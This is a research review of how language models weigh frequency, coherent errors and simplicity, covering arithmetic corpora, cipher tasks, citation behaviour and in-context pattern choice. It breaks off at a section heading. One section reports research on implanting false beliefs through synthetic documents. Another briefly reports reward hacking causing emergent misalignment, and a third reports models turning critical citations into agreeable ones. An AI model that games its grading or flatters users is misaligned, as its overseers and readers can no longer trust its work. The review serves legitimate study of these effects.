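Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one in the same format, so the models couldn't use style or frequency to tell which was right. They also couldn't use outside knowledge, because they were trained on nothing else.

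Some of the corpora contain random errors. A program replaces one step of the solution with a plausible miscalculation, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15, and the mistakes in different problems are unrelated. Other corpora contain coherent errors, where a single false rule produces every wrong answer to a given type of problem. One such rule expands a(b + c) into ab + c, so 3(2x + 5) always becomes 6x + 5.

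Krestnikov used description length to predict that models would favour correct answers over random errors but not over coherent ones. When the errors are random, a compressor has to store the correct rules and also a separate mistake for each problem. When they are coherent, it only has to store one more short rule, which takes about as many bits as the correct one.

### Why a model can win every pair without a preference

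Researchers usually test for such a preference by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to a correct answer and to one wrong answer. Suppose the errors on a problem can take ten forms, and a model has learned that half of all answers are wrong but not which error goes with which problem. If its probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, it gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.05 to each error. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as the wrong one in every comparison, although the wrong answers together get half the probability. Even with two forms of error, the correct answer would always be more probable, by 0.5 to 0.25. An experimenter can therefore raise the score just by making the errors more varied.

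Krestnikov repairs this by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error-generating program could have produced:

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + … + P(falseₙ)]

In the example, the share is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 0.5. A model that matches frequencies gets this score however many forms the errors can take. The measure requires a complete list of possible errors. A program that makes arithmetic mistakes can supply one (an average of 12 per problem in the main corpus), but nobody can write such a list for most natural text.

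The two measures can disagree. In one experiment, the corpus used a set of compact false rules and picked one at random for each problem. When the set grew from one rule to two, pair accuracy, the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the correct answer, rose from 47% to 79%, but the summed share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The first version of the paper made the rise in pair accuracy its main argument. A compressor needs one extra bit per problem to record which of two false rules applies, and this extra bit seemed to be what favoured the truth. Krestnikov has withdrawn the experiment as evidence for that explanation, and now uses it to show how much a pairwise score can rise when wrong answers merely split the same total probability.

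### Random errors against a coherent rule

The results for four sizes of model appear below. In the last column, the correct and false solutions have the same number of tokens.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
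| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

When the errors in its training data are random, an 86-million-parameter model gives the correct answer 59.0% of the probability, nine points more than if it simply matched how often each answer appeared. Pair accuracy is 37 points above chance, which makes the effect look about four times as large. When the wrong answers follow a coherent false rule, the correct answer has no advantage at any model size.

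The nine-point lean towards the correct version is modest, and the training loss barely penalises it. A model that matches the frequencies in the data has a loss of one bit per problem for predicting which version comes next, while one that always gives the correct version a probability of 59% has a loss of 1.024 bits. Some other feature of the network or its training must produce the lean.

The shares below 50% in the smaller models do not show that these models prefer errors. To calibrate the measure, Krestnikov trained models on a related arithmetic corpus without errors, where the correct share should be 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million, so the smallest model gave more than a third of the probability to wrong answers it had never seen. This misplaced probability could hide a small preference for the truth. The first version of the paper reported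 a preference at every size, a claim Krestnikov has also withdrawn. On a second corpus, in which each problem appears with either a correct or a wrong solution, the correct share was 59.4% at 86 million parameters and already 57.6% at 12 million.

Krestnikov also withdrew the claim that models slightly favour coherent errors because the false rules produce simpler text. Before correcting for length, the correct share against coherent errors ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. But the false solutions were 0.58 tokens shorter on average, which raises their probability. About half of the shortfall below 50% disappears when the lengths match, and Krestnikov now draws no conclusion from it.

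The kind of error in the training data also affects the answers models write. On 500 test problems, the largest models solved 52.8% after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones. A model that always writes its most probable next token can produce the right answer just because the wrong answers split their probability, so this result isn't clean evidence of a preference for truth.

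The result for coherent errors also holds in ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text preferred the true version in 46% to 49% of pairs, depending on their size. With random replacements the figure was about 70%, but this doesn't show whether the models favour the simplest explanation. A paragraph typically had eight names to replace, which allows so many false versions that a model matching only frequency would prefer the true version in nearly every pair.

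### A longer false rule does no worse

If models favour short descriptions, they should reject a complicated false rule more firmly than a simple one. To test this, Krestnikov built a ladder of false rules for multiplication:

false product = a × b + T[ |a| mod L ]

T is a fixed table of L numbers, and the remainder after dividing a by L determines which one to add. Suppose L is 4 and the table is 3, −2, 5, 1. For 7 × 8, dividing 7 by 4 leaves a remainder of 3, which selects the last entry, so the rule gives 56 + 1 = 57. With L = 1, the rule adds the same number every time. With L = 64, a model has to memorise 64 numbers, but the calculation is otherwise the same.

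| Numbers in the table (L) | Correct share against the one false answer in the corpus | Correct share against all false answers the rule could give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 51.9% |
| 16 | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| 64 | 71.8% | 51.3% |

For models with 86 million parameters, the rise in the first column of results disappears in the full sum, so it is not strong evidence of a preference for short rules. The rise appears because a model that has not memorised the table spreads its probability over the possible offsets, which makes any single false answer look weak. In smaller models the full share falls as the table grows, partly because of the leak. Krestnikov has therefore withdrawn the claim that models reject false systems more strongly when those systems have longer descriptions, and treats compression as a motivation for the experiments rather than a mechanism they measured.

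The bottom rung of the ladder is an exception to the result for coherent errors. Adding the same number to every product is a consistent rule that gives one false answer per problem, yet models still preferred the correct answer 55.6% of the time at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Unlike the other coherent rules, it corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the exception. The rule may be at a disadvantage because "multiply, then add 3" contains the correct rule plus an extra step, whereas expanding a(b + c) into ab + c is no longer than the correct expansion. However, rules with longer tables did not do worse, as they should have if extra length counted against a false rule.

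Consistency with other calculations may also matter. When Krestnikov added steps that tied the coherent errors to checks in another area of mathematics, pair accuracy at 3.5 million parameters rose from 47.2% to 70.9%. There is no summed share for this condition, so it is unclear how much of the rise reflects a real preference.

### Errors with a pattern the model can learn

The ladder changed the number of plausible wrong answers along with the length of the rule. A further experiment kept the list of scored answers fixed at about 17.5 per problem and varied only how the corpus chose which one to print. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem picks an offset from a table of ten. For 23 × 14, the digit 3 might mean "add 6", which turns 322 into 328. Other versions use the sum of two or three last digits, which is harder to learn. Krestnikov ran these tests on problems that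 the models had not seen in training, with models of up to 3.08 billion parameters:

| How the corpus chooses the wrong answer | Correct share, 474 million parameters | Correct share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| From the sum of all the numbers in the problem (never learned) | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| From three last digits | 48.8% | not tested |
| From two last digits | 49.2% | not tested |
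| From one last digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| By one coherent rule (scored against its one false answer) | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| Corpus without errors | 97.2% | 99.0% |

When the model could learn the pattern of errors, the correct answer's share of the probability fell below half. Krestnikov concludes that the predictability of the errors matters, not the length of the rule behind them. The model learned the pattern only in part, however, and the correct answer remained more probable than the wrong answer that fitted the pattern. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer received about 65% of the probability split between those two. Across all answers, roughly 43% went to the correct answer, 24% to the wrong answer that fitted the pattern, and 33% to other wrong answers.

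Frequency matching predicts 50% in every row except the last, so the 43% needs an explanation. The pattern may have drawn probability towards the false answers. Or the models may have learned the arithmetic less well and been less sure of the correct answer. The corpora with random and with patterned errors contained different problems, so the models' skill could differ for reasons unrelated to the pattern. Krestnikov deleted the weights and kept only ratios of probabilities, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

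The case of three last digits also complicates the conclusion about predictability. The correct answer scored 91.6% there against the single wrong answer in the corpus. A model that had not learned the pattern and spread its errors evenly over ten offsets would score 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or 90.9%. These errors were therefore almost entirely unpredictable to the model, yet the correct share was 48.8%, compared with 55% for random errors. The random errors also came from a wider range, about 17.5 answers instead of ten, so variety may explain some of the correct answer's advantage over them.

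These experiments cover a limited range of scales and subjects. The largest models completed less than half of one pass through their training corpus, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Architecture may matter too. The models in the table follow the design of Qwen3, a recent family of open models, but a model of 413 million parameters built like the older GPT-2 had a correct share of only 51.2% against random errors. Nearly all the controlled results come from one family of mathematical problems, in which the correct answers follow a short rule. Many facts, such as the date of a battle, follow no rule, so we can't assume models would favour them over scattered errors in the same way.

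### When wrong answers are in the majority

Once coherent errors outnumber correct answers, models follow the majority. Krestnikov varied the mix for the smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters:

| Share of the corpus with coherent errors | Pairs in which the model prefers the false answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

Each problem has only one false answer, so the comparison isn't distorted by errors being split among several answers. The percentages are shares of answer pairs, not probabilities. A model that perfectly matched the corpus frequencies would prefer the false answer in every pair once errors made up more than half the corpus. The small model's preferences varied from problem to problem, but it showed no sign of a preference for true answers strong enough to outweigh a modest majority of errors.

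Random errors mislead a model less than the same number of copies of one error. When the corpus contained four random errors for every correct answer, the correct share in the models with 86 million parameters was 36.1%, or 31.4% after matching for length, compared with the 20% that frequency matching would give. Wrong answers together then have most of the probability, but it is divided among them, so the correct answer can still be the most likely single answer. Krestnikov notes that filtering training data by looking for diverse errors would miss coordinated ones.

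### Style as a clue to the majority

The right and wrong solutions in these corpora look alike, but in ordinary text the style of a passage often hints at how reliable it is. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether models use such hints when claims conflict. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting versions of their birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. Five biographies of each person stated the first version in one style and five stated the second in another, so both versions were equally common. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, an open pretrained model, on these biographies and then checked which version of each fact it assigned the higher probability.

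The model preferred the version from newspaper-style text in 63.9% of comparisons with novel-style text and 60.7% of those with social media posts. It preferred correctly spelled text to misspelled text in 59.5% of comparisons. Newspapers and scientific reports were about even. The model still preferred newspapers to novels, in 64.8% of comparisons, when the test statements read like a novel, so it was not just matching the style of the question. These are pairwise scores, but each fact had only one competing version, which avoids the problem of split errors.

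Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour styles whose claims usually agree with the rest of the training text. They tested this with two groups of made-up newspapers, which the model could not have learned about in pretraining. The groups gave conflicting biographies of invented people. For some of these people, additional biographies in a neutral style supported one group or the other. For the rest, each group supplied a single biography and no other text settled the conflict. When the additional biographies backed the two groups equally, the model had almost no preference about the remaining people. When they backed the first group nine times out of ten, the model tended to accept that group's claims about the remaining people too.

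Frequency can therefore have an indirect effect. When two claims appear equally often, the model favours the one whose source agreed with the majority on other matters. The same method could also undo a preference learned in pretraining. The model's preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when the two had equal support, and reversed when support favoured novels nine to one. The experiments used only artificial biographies and fine-tuning, so they show that agreement with the majority can create a preference for a source, but not that it did so during pretraining.

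This preference helps a model find the truth only if the majority is usually right. It also isn't directly related to simplicity, because the newspaper's version of a birthplace is no simpler than the novel's.

### Implausible claims in thousands of documents

The model had no prior knowledge of the invented people. A false claim about the real world conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining, but the model might still adopt it if enough text repeated it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Believe It or Not* using synthetic document fine-tuning. In this method, one language model writes thousands of news stories, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and researchers then train another model on them.

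The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in the experiments above, on one claim at a time. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The 24 claims ranged from conceivable to absurd. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were false accounts of earlier events, or technical errors such as "Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air". The most absurd claims, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square, contradicted basic knowledge.

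Models typically began to answer in line with a false claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. At 10,000, they did so consistently for most of the plausible claims about earlier events and technical matters. Belief in egregious claims was still growing at 40,000.

But when a claim was egregious, repeating the same text worked less well than using new text. The researchers kept the amount of training the same but cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, so the model saw each one many times. Plausible claims did about as well as before, but for one egregious claim the share of answers that agreed with it fell from 80% to 50%. Variety also affected how widely a model applied a claim. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description could repeat the claim when asked, but used it much less in related tasks. If it believed that cakes bake at 450°F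 instead of 350°F, for instance, it should also expect a bakery's ovens to wear out sooner. The number of times a claim appears in training is therefore a poor measure of its influence unless we also know how many different contexts it appears in.

Each claim received 40,000 documents, so frequency in the new text can't explain why some succeeded and others did not. The probability the model assigned to the false answers before fine-tuning was a better predictor, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most measures. That probability came from pretraining, so it partly reflects how often older text had stated the true version. It may also reflect how many other facts depend on the true version. For example, changing the law of gravity would affect planetary orbits and the length of the year. The experiment does not separate these two influences.

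Enough training text could thus make a model give an implausible claim as its answer to a direct question, but this worked less reliably when something prompted the model to examine the claim. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim. Most of the plausible beliefs survived, but egregious ones were fragile. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to find the error in a passage. The older knowledge was apparently still in the weights, much as both grammatical rules survived in some of the transformers Ahuja and colleagues trained.

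The researchers also implanted 20 false and 20 true claims at once in a smaller model, then trained simple classifiers to tell from its internal activity whether a statement was true. The classifiers recognised most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Recognising a falsehood this way does not prove that the model disbelieved it, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than normal web text, and the classifiers may have picked up traces of this wording.

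Documents that cited famous institutions worked no better than documents that cited invented ones or none. This seems to contradict the findings of Li and colleagues, but the new documents in their biography experiment contradicted each other, and style was one way to choose between them. Slocum and colleagues used documents that all agreed, so there was no need to choose between them by the apparent credibility of their sources.

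Belief in the implanted claims stayed level or increased with model size, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Additional reasoning before answering did little to reduce it, at least up to about 1,200 tokens. Models that started from the false claim rarely abandoned it partway through.

More recent work finds a similar limit when the documents have to change an association rather than a fact. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the grading of its training tasks. Learning to do this can cause emergent misalignment, which the researchers hoped to prevent by first training models on documents describing reward hacking as acceptable. The models did describe it favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned once they learned to do it. Synthetic documents had predictable effects when they added new associations, but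 unpredictable effects when they had to override existing ones.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept any claim placed in a marked field of its prompt. They trained it on documents about 10,000 false claims, then tested it on new ones. The model acted on the new claims without citing the prompt as its source in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training. The training still worked less well for egregious claims when a user pushed back.

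## Where common text wins when it should not matter

Frequency can be a reasonable guide when a model has no better evidence, such as when it has seen two conflicting birthplaces for an invented person. In other tasks, a rule determines the answer. Reversing a list of words, for example, requires only the list, whether or not anyone has written the result before. If a model still does better when the result is a familiar sentence, frequency is affecting its output even though it is irrelevant to the correct answer.

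### A prediction from next-word training

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, started from the task that shapes a language model, which is predicting the next word of internet text. They expected this training to leave traces even when people use the model for something else. Their argument uses Bayes' rule. Given an input such as a coded message, the most probable output is the one with the highest value of

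P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is the likelihood, and the second is the prior, which here is how probable the output is as a piece of text. If only one output could have produced the input, every other output has a likelihood of zero and the prior can't matter. But neural networks rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero. Unless a model has mastered the task, several outputs keep some probability, and the prior affects which one it produces.

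Suppose a coded sentence decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" From the code alone, a model that has only partly learned it might judge the last word 100 times as likely to be "owl" as "own". If "own" is 1,000 times as common as "owl" in that position in ordinary text, the combined odds are 10 to 1 for "own", and the model gives the wrong answer.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should resemble that of a system that calculates a prior and a likelihood, not that the model does the calculation itself. They also predict that improbable answers will be harder for a model to produce, not impossible. They therefore used plain prompts for most tests, although they knew that asking for step-by-step work could raise accuracy a great deal.

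### The same algorithm with probable and improbable answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" People use rot-13 in online forums to hide spoilers. Decoding it takes the same steps whatever the message says.

McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news service as their probable answers. To make less probable answers, they replaced some of the words with others of the same length that were grammatical but unlikely in context, producing sentences such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" To make the least probable answers, they shuffled the words of these altered sentences, leaving the first and last in place. The coded messages were about equally probable in all three sets, so any difference in accuracy had to come from how probable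 the answers were.

GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the least probable ones. The gap appeared in other tasks too, though its size varied:

| Task for GPT-4 | Accuracy, most probable answers | Accuracy, least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
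| Joining the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

Shuffled sentences are strange in many ways, so these figures alone don't show that the model was replacing improbable text with probable text. A more targeted test does show this. The researchers changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but unlikely one, such as "owl" for "own", and encoded the result. GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 both gave the expected word more often than the unlikely word that had been encoded. For example, "a very beige responsibility" came out as "a very big responsibility". This tendency is useful when the odd word is a typing mistake, as it usually is in ordinary text.

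The errors also changed with the model's skill, as the Bayesian argument predicts, because a model that can extract almost nothing from the input relies almost entirely on its prior. GPT-4 knew rot-13 fairly well, and its wrong answers were an average of 3.4 single-character edits from the correct sentence. In rot-10, which it could hardly decode at all, the average was 68.4, and the model often wrote something famous instead. For example, it decoded a message about a doctor who founded a university as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

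Some errors came from the context of the prompt. When decoding another cipher, GPT-4 wrote "decryption" where the answer was "decision". "Decryption" is the rarer word in general, but the instructions were about ciphers, which made it more probable in that prompt.

### Common and rare versions of a task

How common the task is matters too, not just how common the answer is. When the answers were ordinary sentences, GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages whose letters had been shifted by 1 and 76% of those shifted by 3, the shift Julius Caesar used, but only 2% of those shifted by 2. Its accuracy was at least 50% for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and below 3% for the other 22.

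This comes close to testing simplicity against frequency. All 25 shifts use the same algorithm, and if any are simpler, they are the small ones, which require less counting. Yet GPT-4 did far better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 2. Similarly, it could sometimes multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it never succeeded in multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. In both cases, however, the prompt told GPT-4 which rule to use, so the tests show which rules it could carry out without testing which it would choose as an explanation.

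A rare version of a task might also be harder for some reason unrelated to frequency. McCoy and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 sort lists. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order in a large sample of web text, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but only 32% in reverse. Ascending and descending numerical order are about equally common in the same sample, and GPT-4's accuracy was 82% and 80% respectively, so sorting in reverse is not harder in itself.

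In one counting test, language models were far more accurate when the right answer was a number common in text. Larger numbers are both rarer in text and harder to count to, so the researchers controlled for size by picking numbers at least twice as common as their neighbours and comparing accuracy on each with accuracy on the two numbers below it and the two above. When given 29 letters to count, GPT-4 answered 30, the more common number.

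The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found the same effects of probability. All of these models are now several generations old.

### What reasoning training changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. This training rewards something other than predicting text, so it might have removed the effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests to find out, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

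Accuracy improved most on the rare versions of tasks. Earlier models could hardly join the second letters of a list of words, while o1 did so with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. On all five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 scored about the same on both. But scores near 100% leave no room for a difference to show, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", o1 sorted the words into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse alphabetical order. When the answers were improbable sentences, it decoded text shifted by 13 letters better than text shifted by 12.

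The probability of the answer still mattered a great deal. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Both figures were higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported its length in "thinking tokens", which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty. In all four tasks where they varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more tokens on rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than on common ones, even though accuracy was nearly identical. The other three pairs of rare and common tasks showed almost no difference in token use. A model can reach the right answer every time and still need more tokens when that answer is unusual, which measuring accuracy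 alone would not reveal.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect survived. The model also generates the chain of thought, so it may still favour probable words at each step. It may also choose between lines of reasoning partly by how plausible their conclusions look. They propose handing such tasks to a component that does not rely on probability, such as one that runs Python code.

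Models have improved a lot since then. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. Models have also become much better at shift ciphers. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested them on seven-letter words with all 25 shifts. With a plain step-by-step prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, decoded between 93.6% and 98.4% of the words, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. GPT-4o decoded 79.5% and Llama 3.1 405B 44.2%.

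The frequency of the shift can't matter much if o3-mini is 98.4% accurate overall. Even if all its errors were on the 22 rare shifts, its accuracy on those would still be about 98%. But Chen and colleagues drew all their words from the most probable fifth of a list, so their test can't show whether o3-mini does worse when the answer is improbable.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) offers a similar comparison. Its benchmark includes the Atbash cipher, which swaps the first letter of the alphabet with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. Atbash is about as simple as a shift cipher but rarer in training text. The reasoning model o4-mini did much better on it than GPT-4o, which suggests that reasoning training helps models apply less familiar rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better still without such training, so models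 can also learn to apply these rules without it.

### Which papers models recommend

Someone who asks a model for references may want the paper with the best evidence, which may not be the most cited one. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) asked ten models for papers on about 100 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and checked the 69,557 references they gave against three databases. Many were fabricated or garbled, but 40,529 matched real publications. The median citation count for the matched references ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to about 1,130 for GPT-5-nano. Naser puts the typical citation count in the four fields at 50 to 100, without giving a source.

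The models' references were therefore between 4 and 23 times as highly cited as the typical paper. This gap may overstate the models' preference for popular work, for two reasons. The prompts asked for "the most important and influential papers" or "the most significant recent advances", and a human expert would also answer such a request with famous papers. The medians also exclude references that Naser could not confirm. If models make more errors when they cite obscure papers, more of those references will have been excluded, leaving the better-known ones.

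Using the median paper as the baseline is also a problem. Imagine a field with 90 papers that have 50 citations each and 10 that have 1,000 each. The median paper has 50 citations, but the top ten receive 10,000 of the field's 14,500 citations, or 69%. A model that named each paper as often as people cite it would therefore usually name one with 1,000 citations. It would appear to favour popular papers by a factor of 20, even though it favoured them no more than people do.

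Naser's other results fit the idea that models cite what they have read about most. Fabrication was least common in AI research (26.6%), which is abundant online, and most common in structural engineering (50.1%). Different models also cited some of the same works. Titles given by three or more models matched a real publication 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for titles given by only one. Agreement between models is good evidence that a paper exists, but much weaker evidence that it is the best one on the subject, since the models may all have learned about it from the same web pages. Naser left out reasoning models and the largest commercial systems, so the figures describe small and mid-sized models.

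### Whether models amplify human habits

A fairer baseline is what people chose to cite in the same papers. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language technology. All were released after the tested models' training data ended. The researchers removed each sentence that contained a citation and asked six models to write a replacement that cited the same number of real papers. A separate model labelled every sentence, human or generated, as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or only mentioning it.

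The models generally chose papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers people cited for the same purpose. GPT-5.1's ratio was 3.6. This comparison already accounts for people's own preference for famous papers, so the result is much better evidence of amplification than Naser's medians. Liu and colleagues report that earlier audits also found that models broadly follow human citing but lean further toward highly cited work.

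Some of the gap may still have other causes. The models tended to cite older papers, which have had longer to collect citations. Depending on the model, between 18% and 60% of references matched no record and were left out of the comparison, compared with 13% of the human references. The main patterns remained when the researchers repeated the analysis on only the sentences where every model had given a traceable reference.

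Always giving the most probable answer can also amplify popularity, just as it helped correct answers against scattered errors in Krestnikov's experiments. If authors cite one paper in 30% of sentences of a certain kind and seven others in 10% each, a model that learned these proportions exactly and always gave the most probable answer would cite the first paper every time. Liu and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of zero, which makes them choose the most probable token at each step. Their results therefore show that the models' output amplifies popularity, but the underlying probabilities might only match how often each paper is cited.

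The models did not copy every human citation habit. People cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7% to 10% of the cases that the researchers could trace, while the models cited the author's own circle in at most 1.6%. Models have little information about who works with whom, and a collaborator's paper may be obscure to everyone else. The models did strengthen the human bias toward famous work, which shows up in how often text mentions that work.

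### From strings and citations to theories

The cipher results are only indirect evidence that a model choosing between two theories will pick the more popular one, because they concern the probability of a string of words rather than of a theory. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports that three simple word statistics accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities models gave to words in ordinary sentences. These were the word's frequency, how often it follows the few words before it, and how similar its meaning is to that of the surrounding words. The models had up to 12 billion parameters and no chatbot training.

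None of these measures records how often a claim is asserted in text. The same claim can be expressed in common or rare wording, as Lu and colleagues' paraphrases illustrate. To test whether models favour popular theories, an experimenter would have to vary how often a claim is asserted while keeping its wording equally probable.

Better reasoning can help less with rival theories than with ciphers. A coded message has one correct reading, so a model that decodes more carefully reduces the likelihood of "own" toward zero, and the prior stops mattering. When two theories predict the evidence equally well, careful reasoning cannot separate them, and the choice still depends on the prior. The progress from GPT-4 to o3-mini therefore does not guarantee that frequency no longer affects models' answers when the evidence leaves a question open.

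Citations are closer to theories, but a highly cited paper may really be the better one. Other researchers may have used its method, repeated its experiment or failed to find a mistake in it. Citing a paper also doesn't mean accepting its conclusions. About 19% of the human citation sentences in Liu and colleagues' sample contrasted with the work they cited.

The models wrote fewer contrasting sentences, between 10.7% and 17.2%, and this may matter more for rival hypotheses than the citation counts do. In one case, the human author had cited a study arguing that language models fail at a practical form of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a paper titled "Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models". It was given only the sentences on either side, which didn't show that the author meant to object. But across the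 whole sample, models turned contrasting sentences into supporting ones more often (12.5% to 31.1% of cases) than the reverse (3.6% to 7.6%). Letting GPT-5.1 search the web made almost no difference.

Popularity does not clearly explain this shift. When the models did write contrasting sentences, the works they chose were not cited much more often than those people chose, and the works chosen by Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku were cited less often. However, the models' choices were 1.6 to 3.3 years older, a larger age gap than for other kinds of citation. Liu and colleagues suggest that chatbots' general tendency to be agreeable may contribute to the shift.

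Separating the effect of popularity from that of merit would require papers that differ in only one of them. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) used a suitable design to study gender. It gave four models the title and abstract of an article, with a list of 20 to 48 papers the article had cited, and asked for the most relevant ones. Each listed paper appeared sometimes with invented male author names and sometimes with invented female ones, so its content could not explain a difference. On lists of at least 30 papers where most of the names were male, three of the four models were more likely to choose a paper if it had male names. No model showed a significant preference on evenly balanced lists. An experimenter could similarly swap citation counts between papers to see whether a model's choice follows the count or the abstract.

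## Choosing between a simple and a complex pattern in the prompt

Researchers who train a small network can control how often simple and complex patterns appear in its training data, then give it a prompt that both fit. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, built such tests from pairs of pattern classes in which the complex class can reproduce everything the simple class can, so fit alone never gives a reason to use the simple class.

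### Chains of symbols

In a Markov chain, the probability of each symbol depends only on the few symbols before it. A first-order chain uses the last symbol, and a third-order chain uses the last three. Every first-order chain is also a third-order chain in which the two earlier symbols make no difference.

Deora and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences made up of the symbols A, B and C. They generated each training sequence with a new random chain, which was equally likely to be first-order or third-order. The model had to learn to estimate a chain's probabilities from the sequence itself, because memorising chains would not have helped. They then fixed the weights and tested the model on sequences from chains it had never seen.

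The researchers could tell which hypothesis the model was using because the two classes use different counts to predict the next symbol. Suppose a sequence of 300 symbols ends in A, B, C. If the chain is first-order, the estimate uses every symbol that followed a C. If A followed 50 of the 100 earlier Cs, the estimate for A is 50%. If the chain is third-order, the estimate uses only the symbols that followed A, B, C. If A came next in 7 of 11 such cases, the estimate is 64%. They compared the model's probabilities with each set of estimates using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

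After enough training, the model's predictions matched the first-order counts on first-order sequences and the third-order counts on third-order sequences. A model trained on first-order and second-order chains also used the right counts for each.

### More unknowns than examples

The researchers also tested linear regression, where the model sees several inputs with their outputs and must predict the output for a new one. Each input is a list of 10 or 20 numbers, and the output is a weighted sum of them. In the complex class every number has its own random weight, while in the simple class the second half of the weights are zero.

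A simple and a complex class of patterns can both fit the same example but predict different outputs for the next one. Suppose each input has two numbers, the output is their weighted sum, and the input (1, 1) gives the output 2. In the simple class, the second weight is zero, so the weights must be 2 and 0. In the complex class, many pairs of weights fit, and the standard choice is the smallest weights, 1 and 1. For the new input (3, 1), the simple solution predicts 6 and the complex one predicts 4.

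One example is too few to favour either class here, because the simple class could have fitted any output. When inputs have 20 numbers, the simple class's ten free weights can match any ten examples, but they are extremely unlikely to match an eleventh as well unless the other ten weights really are zero. So with 11 to 19 examples, the evidence favours the simple class even though both classes fit perfectly. In this range, the transformer's predictions were much closer to the simple solution.

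### The penalty for extra parameters

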